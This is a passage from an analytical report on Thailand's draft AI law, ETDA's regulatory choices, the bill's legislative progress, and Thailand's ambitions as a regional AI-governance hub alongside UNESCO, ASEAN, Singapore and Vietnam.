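The 2026 draft relies heavily on sector regulators but does not clearly name a single regulator for AI, as Rajah & Tann's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026) pointed out. According to Digital Policy Alert, an existing national committee would act as the AI authority. A committee can set policy, but another body usually has to handle complaints and inspect systems.

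ETDA would use sector regulators on the grounds that they understand the risks in their own industries best. This is convincing for banks, since the central bank already knows how lenders work. But some of the organisations that commented in 2025 doubted that all the regulators were ready, and the image generator doesn't belong to any sector. Its case would have gone to the AIGC under the 2025 principles, but it is hard to say who would take it under the new draft. ETDA ought to settle this before the bill reaches the cabinet.

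Keeping the AIGC out of enforcement has some merit because it advises organisations on their AI systems. A hospital will be less frank about a faulty chatbot if its adviser can also penalise the hospital.

### Is the draft too vague?

Rajah & Tann also objected that the draft gives little guidance on which precautions are adequate or how anyone would assess compliance. Later decrees and guidelines will have to provide much of this detail.

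ETDA defended this method in 2025 by arguing that regulators should decide which uses of AI in their own fields are risky. A decree is also easier to update than an act, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But parliament would vote on the law without knowing whom it would cover. One government could leave the high-risk list almost empty, and the next could fill it with products already on the market.

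Touchapon Kraisingkorn, who heads AI Labs at the Thai company Amity Group, suggested objective criteria in 2025, such as a system's number of users and the damage it could do. He also wanted lighter duties for small and medium-sized companies. ETDA could adopt both ideas and still use decrees if the act set the criteria and the government listed the systems by decree. The summaries of the 2026 draft mention no such criteria.

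### Is strict liability fair?

Under the 2025 principles, a provider of high-risk AI that ignored recognised risk standards would not automatically have broken the law, but it could have been liable if harm followed. This gave providers a clear reason to follow the standards. Under the 2026 draft, a provider could have to pay for harm even if it had followed all of them.

The case for strict liability is that victims can rarely prove negligence. The company holds the evidence, and even its developers may not be able to explain why a model gave a particular answer. The company can also spread the cost through its prices or insurance, which a patient cannot do.

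However, a small developer may be unable to get insurance, and a foreign one may stop serving Thailand. Strict liability also works best when the maker controls the product, as with a faulty kettle, but an image generator does what its users ask. I think the strict liability rule makes sense for high-risk systems that fail in normal use, but for general-purpose tools ETDA should add a defence for deliberate misuse by someone else if the company took reasonable steps to prevent it.

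### Could Thailand use the laws it has?

Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of the country's securities regulator, argued in September 2026 that Thailand should not rush into a strict law like the EU's. He wanted the government to apply existing law to immediate problems, such as fake voices in scams and discrimination in hiring, and to study the effects of regulation before drafting. He preferred Singapore's practical guidelines as a model, according to Post Today's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026). He also said a broad legal definition of AI would catch harmless systems, while a narrow one would miss dangerous ones.

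He is right about the fake voices, which fraud law already covers, but his hiring example is weaker. A rejected applicant can use discrimination law only if she suspects discrimination, and she may never learn that software sorted the applications. In 2025 ETDA was considering giving people the right to know when AI is used and to contest its decisions, which would help her more than a general ban on discrimination.

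Like ETDA, Pachara wants rules that vary with risk and wants regular reviews with companies, academics and civil society. They differ mainly over how soon Thailand needs a new act and how strict it should be.

On balance, Thailand does need some binding law. ETDA's guidelines cannot make a foreign company appoint a representative or compensate a victim, and existing law doesn't clearly do so either. A fairly short act could fill these gaps without data localisation or an open-ended power to license AI systems, and ETDA could leave both for later without losing much protection.

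### Since the consultation closed

After the consultation, ETDA has to review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the draft. The responsible ministry then asks the cabinet to approve the draft in principle, and after that it goes through the ordinary legislative process.

Thailand's annual human rights assembly discussed AI on August 27, 2026, and planned to push for the AI bill as a way to assess risks and settle who is responsible for harm, according to The Active's *สร้างระบบนิเวศ AI ที่เคารพสิทธิมนุษยชน* (2026). ETDA put less emphasis on the bill that month. Spring News reported that ETDA's AI governance plans for 2027 were impact assessments, risk testing and training.

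The cabinet had apparently not approved the AI bill by late October. On October 20, ministers reviewed 39 bills that the cabinet had already approved. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) shows that five of these were still with the Council of State, the government's legal drafting body, and that the AI bill was not one of them. The other 34 had moved further along, and the AI bill is unlikely to have got that far in two months. The 34 included a bill on liability for defective goods, which may overlap with ETDA's strict liability rule where a product contains AI.

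On November 18, Post Today reported that ETDA was still pushing for the bill. During the consultation, Rajah & Tann estimated that enactment would take six to 24 months, which would mean between early 2027 and summer 2028. The early date no longer looks achievable. The national roadmap's target is to have an AI law by 2027.

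## What part does he want Thailand to play in ASEAN and internationally?

Chaichana wants Thailand to be a regional centre for AI governance, where neighbouring countries can find tools and training. In ETDA's press release *ETDA to Host AI Governance Week 2026* (2026), he called the event a milestone in "strengthening its role as a regional hub for Responsible AI and AI Governance". According to GovInsider's paraphrase of his June 29 keynote, the AIGPC would develop tools, training and international cooperation suited to Thailand and share them across ASEAN.

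Rojana Lamlert, Chaichana's colleague at ETDA and the head of the centre, said it would help countries in the region adapt AI governance to their own circumstances rather than copy one country's model, Thailand4 reported. ETDA also wanted Thailand to work with UNESCO to train other developing countries in AI ethics, according to Bangkok Post's *Thailand in drive to promote AI ethics*, which quoted another ETDA colleague, Sak Segkhoonthod.

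If Laos's health ministry wanted a chatbot for rural clinics, it could probably use much of ETDA's impact assessment playbook, because the questions about who might be harmed and who is responsible are the same in both countries. It would still have to test the chatbot in Lao and check that it complies with Lao law. Thai and Lao are closely related languages, so Thai testers might help more than experts from further away.

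The digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, has made larger claims than Chaichana. On July 7, 2026, he told a UN meeting in Geneva that Thailand could serve as a real-world "AI Governance Sandbox", where governments, companies, academics and civil society would test governance frameworks together. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises the speech in *Thailand's statement at the High-level Governmental Plenary* (2026). Later that month he told a Huawei summit that Thailand wanted to be a hub for "trusted AI" and invited technology companies to build and test AI there, according to Xinhua's *Thailand urges global tech partners to help build "trusted AI" hub* (2026).

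These aims could conflict. A country trying to attract technology companies has a reason to make its tests lenient, and neighbours that rely on Thai guidance will want to know that it wasn't weakened to please investors. ETDA could reassure them by publishing the results of both failed and successful tests.

### UNESCO's standard and Thailand's assessment

Much of what ETDA hopes to share comes from UNESCO. In 2021, 193 countries adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It bases principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy on human rights, human dignity and environmental sustainability, and sets out what governments can do in 11 policy areas. Countries apply it voluntarily, but UNESCO doesn't think voluntary rules are enough for companies. In the foreword to UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), its assistant director-general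 Lidia Brito wrote that light-touch regulation is not enough and called for capable governments with suitable laws.

UNESCO uses the readiness assessment to find out what a country would need to follow the Recommendation. A national team examines laws, institutions, statistics and opinions in five areas, then identifies gaps and proposes remedies, without ranking the country against others.

The research centre NECTEC and its parent agency led the work in Thailand, and ETDA contributed. The Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, consulted the people concerned and helped write the recommendations, which drew on surveys, interviews and consultations with more than 30 institutions. The European Union funded the work.

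| Area | What Thailand already had | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | Laws on personal data, cybersecurity and platforms | No right to object to automated decisions, and no risk classes for AI |
| Society and culture | Good internet access and online public services | No duty to tell people when AI is used in a decision about them |
| Science and education | 29% of graduates in science and technology subjects | Research spending of only 1.21% of GDP |
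| Economy | 18% of firms using AI and 74% preparing to | A shortage of about 80,000 AI professionals |
| Technology and infrastructure | More than 89% of people online | No established system for testing, auditing or certifying AI |

The lack of a testing system is the most awkward of these gaps for a country that wants to teach AI governance. UNESCO also described Thailand's institutional capacity to oversee AI as "still nascent". It criticised the annual report on the national AI strategy for listing achievements without analysing the problems, which makes it hard for anyone, including Thailand's neighbours, to learn from them.

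The recommendations included a risk framework for AI in critical sectors, ethical rules for government purchases, testing facilities, a regulatory sandbox and AI ethics in the school curriculum. ETDA has since worked on several of these. The draft act covers risk classes, a sandbox and government contracts, and ETDA's playbook, red-teaming contest and schools framework cover some of the rest.

But the act is still a draft, and a contest is much less than a permanent testing facility. It is also unclear how much of this work the assessment prompted, since ETDA had proposed a sandbox by early 2023. UNESCO's findings probably supported a programme ETDA already wanted.

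### What Thailand and UNESCO agreed in Bangkok

UNESCO held its third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok from June 24 to 27, 2025, with over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. ETDA's centre was due to co-host it. Chaichana was in the Thai delegation at a ministerial session on the first day, but Prasert Jantararuangtong, then the digital minister, proposed the AIGPC as a regional centre, according to The Reporter Asia's *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum* (2025).

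Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra then met UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay. They agreed to designate the AIGPC as a UNESCO regional partner for putting the Recommendation into practice, according to ETDA's *Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI* (2025). As a partner, the centre is supposed to train people from across Asia and the Pacific, run certification programmes, do research and help countries respond to AI-generated fraud. Paetongtarn also said Thailand was developing a tool to track how well countries were following the Recommendation, as reported in The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025).

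This account of the agreement comes from ETDA. According to The Thaiger's *UNESCO: Thailand primed to lead ASEAN AI revolution*, UNESCO has spoken of Thailand's potential as an AI training hub, which is encouraging but falls short of a designation.

ETDA also wants the AIGPC to become a UNESCO Category 2 Centre. UNESCO lends its name to such a centre and works with it, but the host country runs and funds it. ETDA expects the process, which includes feasibility studies and an evaluation by UNESCO, to last until early 2028. The status could persuade neighbouring countries that the centre is more than an arm of the Thai government, but they would still judge it by the quality of its advice.

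The forum also produced more concrete results. ETDA, NECTEC and DataDotOrg signed an agreement to train 10,000 AI and data professionals, and Thai officials discussed AI ethics with Indonesia, according to ACN Newswire's *GFEAI 2025 Concludes Successfully* (2025). Training that many people would meet about an eighth of Thailand's own shortage, so Thailand may struggle to spare many experts for its neighbours.

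The Thai government announced a 2026 master class in AI strategy and governance that would bring participants from ten countries to Bangkok to compare governance strategies and ways of carrying them out. Such a class costs little and suits Chaichana's view that no single framework fits every country, because participants can adopt only what they need.

### ASEAN's guide, Singapore and Vietnam

In February 2024, ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the voluntary ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. It is meant to make AI frameworks more consistent across countries, according to the OECD article *A dynamic dialogue with Southeast Asia*. Organisations that follow it set up internal oversight, decide how closely people should control each system, manage the system's risks in operation and communicate with the people it affects.

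The ministers added a supplement on generative AI at their January 2025 meeting in Bangkok. It deals with problems such as deepfakes, invented facts and copyright infringement, and recommends that governments develop testing, incident reporting and ways to trace where content came from. ASEAN members also signed a declaration that month to cooperate more closely on AI and against online scams, according to Ahmad (2025) in *ASEAN Signs Bangkok Digital Declaration to Fight Cyber Scams*.

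UNESCO says Thailand contributed to ASEAN's work on AI governance and ethics, but does not say what ETDA itself supplied. Singapore's influence is easier to see, because the ASEAN guide follows the four-part structure of the Model AI Governance Framework, which Singapore published in 2019. ETDA's three levels of human control also appear in Singapore's framework, so Thailand seems to have followed Singapore's lead on written guidance and adapted its work.

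Singapore has no general AI law either, but its voluntary approach is further along. It backs its guidance with AI Verify, a software toolkit for testing AI systems, and in January 2026 it issued a framework for AI agents, which ETDA's generative AI guideline wasn't written to cover. As ASEAN's next chair, Singapore intends to promote shared AI tools and make it easier for companies to use data across borders, according to Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*. These plans overlap with what Chaichana wants the AIGPC to do. A small Cambodian company could benefit from both countries' tools, but it won't want to complete two versions of the same assessment.

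Vietnam's National Assembly passed a binding general AI law in December 2025. The law took effect in March 2026 and places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. That same month, participants at a Bangkok roundtable expected Thailand to need another two to three years to enact its own law. They complained that companies meanwhile faced overlapping duties under laws on data, consumers, cybersecurity and intellectual property, according to Tech for Good Institute's *Governing Frontier Technologies in Thailand* (2026).

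A government that wants to see how an AI law works in practice will therefore learn more from Vietnam than from Thailand for now. But the delay lets ETDA study Vietnam's mistakes before parliament votes on the Thai bill. In 2024, Chaichana hoped to learn from larger countries' laws in the same way.

### Is Thailand a leader?

At AI Governance Week, Chaichanok said Thailand ranked second globally for social acceptance of AI and fifth for inclusive AI development. He was citing the *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, which Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) compiled at research institutes in China. The rankings cover only the 40 countries in the index.

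Their written findings broadly fit his claim. They reported that public trust in AI was notably high in Thailand, China, Indonesia and Mexico. Thailand also ranked first for gender balance among authors of AI research, although they inferred gender from names, which can be unreliable.

However, neither ranking shows that Thailand governs AI well. Social acceptance is measured mainly through opinion polls about AI, along with a 2022 survey of businesses. Zeng and colleagues found that trust and optimism tend to be higher in poorer countries, so ETDA may have had little to do with Thailand's result. High trust can also be a problem, since people who trust AI too readily may be easier to mislead.

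Inclusivity covers women's participation in AI research, programming and internet use, and internet access for older and poorer people. Three of the five indicators use only OECD data, and Thailand is not an OECD member. The index fills in missing data using a country's other scores, so some of Thailand's figures may be estimates.

The minister could defend his choice, because the index counts both measures under "governance effectiveness". But one would look for evidence of leadership in governance in a different part of the index, which covers laws, standards, oversight bodies and impact assessments. High-income countries averaged 58 points on that part, and middle-income countries averaged 38.

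Few Thais use AI, despite favourable opinions of it. The Nation reported that 10.7 percent used it in the second half of 2025, below the global average of 16.3 percent and far below Singapore's 60.9 percent.

Thailand ranked third in ASEAN in two broader comparisons. In AI preparedness, it was behind Singapore and Malaysia and placed 52nd of 170 countries worldwide, according to UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence*. In the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, it scored 75.8 points for government but only 44.8 for its technology sector, according to BDE's *Thailand's AI Report Card*, a Thai government analysis.

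Thailand is therefore one of ASEAN's better-prepared members, but not its leader. It could still play the role Chaichana wants, because officials in Laos or Cambodia may learn more from a country that has too few specialists and is still working out how to regulate AI than from Singapore, which is far richer. But they would need ETDA to be open about what went wrong, which it rarely is in its press releases.

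### Advanced AI

Around AI Governance Week, Chaichana's remarks on safety were about AI that organisations already use or are about to adopt. He wanted innovation to develop "safely, responsibly, and in line with international standards", and he argued for testing AI systems. He did not discuss in these remarks the danger that a very capable model could escape human control, or whether Thailand should set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests the most advanced models. Singapore has one, and it joined the international network of such institutes at its launch in 2024.

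In November 2026, a Thai deputy digital minister and the country's cybersecurity, digital government and data protection agencies met officials from the White House science and technology office for talks on advanced AI. Bangkokbiznews did not list ETDA among the participants. One proposal was for American specialists to advise Thai agencies on using advanced AI in public services. The two sides also discussed cyber threats and online scams, but Bangkokbiznews did not report any discussion of models escaping control.

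Few ASEAN countries could afford to test the most advanced models on their own. If the AIGPC gets the money and staff to become a real regional centre, a shared testing team would help Thailand's neighbours more than another set of guidelines.
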